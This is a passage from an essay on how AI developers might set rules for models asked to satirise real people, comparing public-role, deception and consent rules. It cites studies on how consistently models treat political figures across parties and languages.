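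The consent rule works badly for rulers. Benatar warns that if offence alone made a joke wrong, it would grant "a moral veto to the hypersensitive". Requiring consent would make that veto official, and the rulers least able to bear criticism would use it most. The opt-out version also fails if the president has opted out and the classmate has never heard of the list, because the model would then refuse the limerick about the president and write the poem about the classmate.

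### Combining the rules

The bribe video is a good reason to use more than one rule. The public-role rule permits it because bribery concerns how a prime minister governs, but the deception rule forbids it. A developer could use the public-role rule to decide whom the model may mock and for what, and let the deception rule override it whenever the result would look or sound like a real recording. The model would then write the limericks about the president and the king and draw the mayor as a clown. It would offer a cartoon or an impossible scene instead of the bribe video, and refuse the poem about the classmate.

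The override is essential because the model would otherwise accept a request that satisfied only one of the two rules. It would make the fake video because the video is about public conduct, and it would write the poem because the poem deceives nobody.

This combination still leaves gaps. The deception rule has to cover believable accusations in text as well as realistic media, or the model could invent a theft for the limerick about the president. The public-role rule is too strict about the birthday roast and the tenant's limerick on her landlord, since neither target has a public role. A developer could make an exception for affectionate jokes, and another for complaints about how a private person has treated the user, as long as the user supplies the facts.

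The sexualised cartoon needs a different rule. The developer could ban sexual images of any real person made without that person's permission, which would treat leaders and private people equally for this one kind of content. This would block some real satire, including anything like Mühl's painting. But the model would not have to judge whether a particular nude makes a political point, so a mistake in that judgment could not leave a student unprotected.

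Other combinations do worse on these eight requests. Equal treatment with the deception rule is simple, easy to test, and handles leaders well, but it still allows the poem about the classmate. A developer could apply the power rule to leaders and the consent rule to everyone else. This would protect the classmate and the man who shouted at the waiter, but it would also let the landlord veto satire and would not stop the fake video.

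Each added rule or exception also requires another judgement that a model can get wrong. A user could describe a classmate as a friend and the poem as a roast. One good clue in that case is that she wants to post the poem on a wall, whereas people read birthday roasts aloud to someone who is in the room.

### The same office, whichever party

A rule based on office has to apply equally to everyone who holds the office. A model that writes a savage limerick about a conservative president's tariffs should write an equally savage one about his socialist successor's taxes. It should do the same for the leaders of Japan, Turkey and China.

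Current models do not manage this for ordinary praise and criticism. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same prompts about 50 pairs of subjects from the American left and right, such as Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz. They told the models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, sometimes adding "Don't hold back!" An AI judge compared the tone of the two answers in each pair, and a separate score measured how helpful each answer was.

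None of the seven leading commercial models reached 50 per cent for consistent tone. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, at 47.4 per cent, and the newer Grok 4.3 did worst, at 25.2 per cent. For satire, this score matters more than the helpfulness score, because a model that writes only mild mockery can still be counted as helpful.

Instructions alone did not solve the problem. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text on even-handedness from Anthropic's system prompt, its tone score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4. In satire, a similar change might lead a model to treat two targets equally by writing a dull limerick about each.

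Training worked better. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to raise the scores of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on tone and from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent on helpfulness. For tone, they rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. Satire has no such midpoint, because a limerick halfway between mockery and praise doesn't work as satire. A developer would instead have to reward pairs of limericks for being equally harsh.

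The choice of pairs also matters. Phan and colleagues matched Donald Trump with Bernie Sanders, who is a senator. Under the public-role rule, a president's decisions give satirists more material than a senator's, so a harsher poem about Trump might reflect his office rather than his party. Warren and Cruz make a fairer pair because both are senators. All 50 pairs come from American or Western politics, so a developer would need other pairs for India or Brazil.

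Testing only in English is not enough either. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write passages for, against and about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against, and found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A judge also rated 14.5 per cent of the paired arguments as uneven. The problems were worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and went in the same direction in all 11 models, so switching to another company's model wouldn't help. The topics were issues rather than leaders, but a request for a limerick about a president's immigration policy involves both.

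Amayuelas and colleagues also found that 88 per cent of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. One screenshot of a model refusing a joke about one party's leader is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The people who rate a model's jokes have political loyalties too. Shoemaker recalls that after the September 11 attacks, the comedian Dennis Miller moved to the right and people on the left said he had stopped being funny. Shoemaker thinks Miller's jokes still had the same structure. A developer that wants to compare limericks about two presidents should hire raters from both parties and check whether the two groups rate the same lines differently.

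A model that applies the same standard to every leader will still write harsher jokes about some than others. If one leader took bribes and her rival did not, the model has more true material about her, and softening her limerick to match his would favour her.
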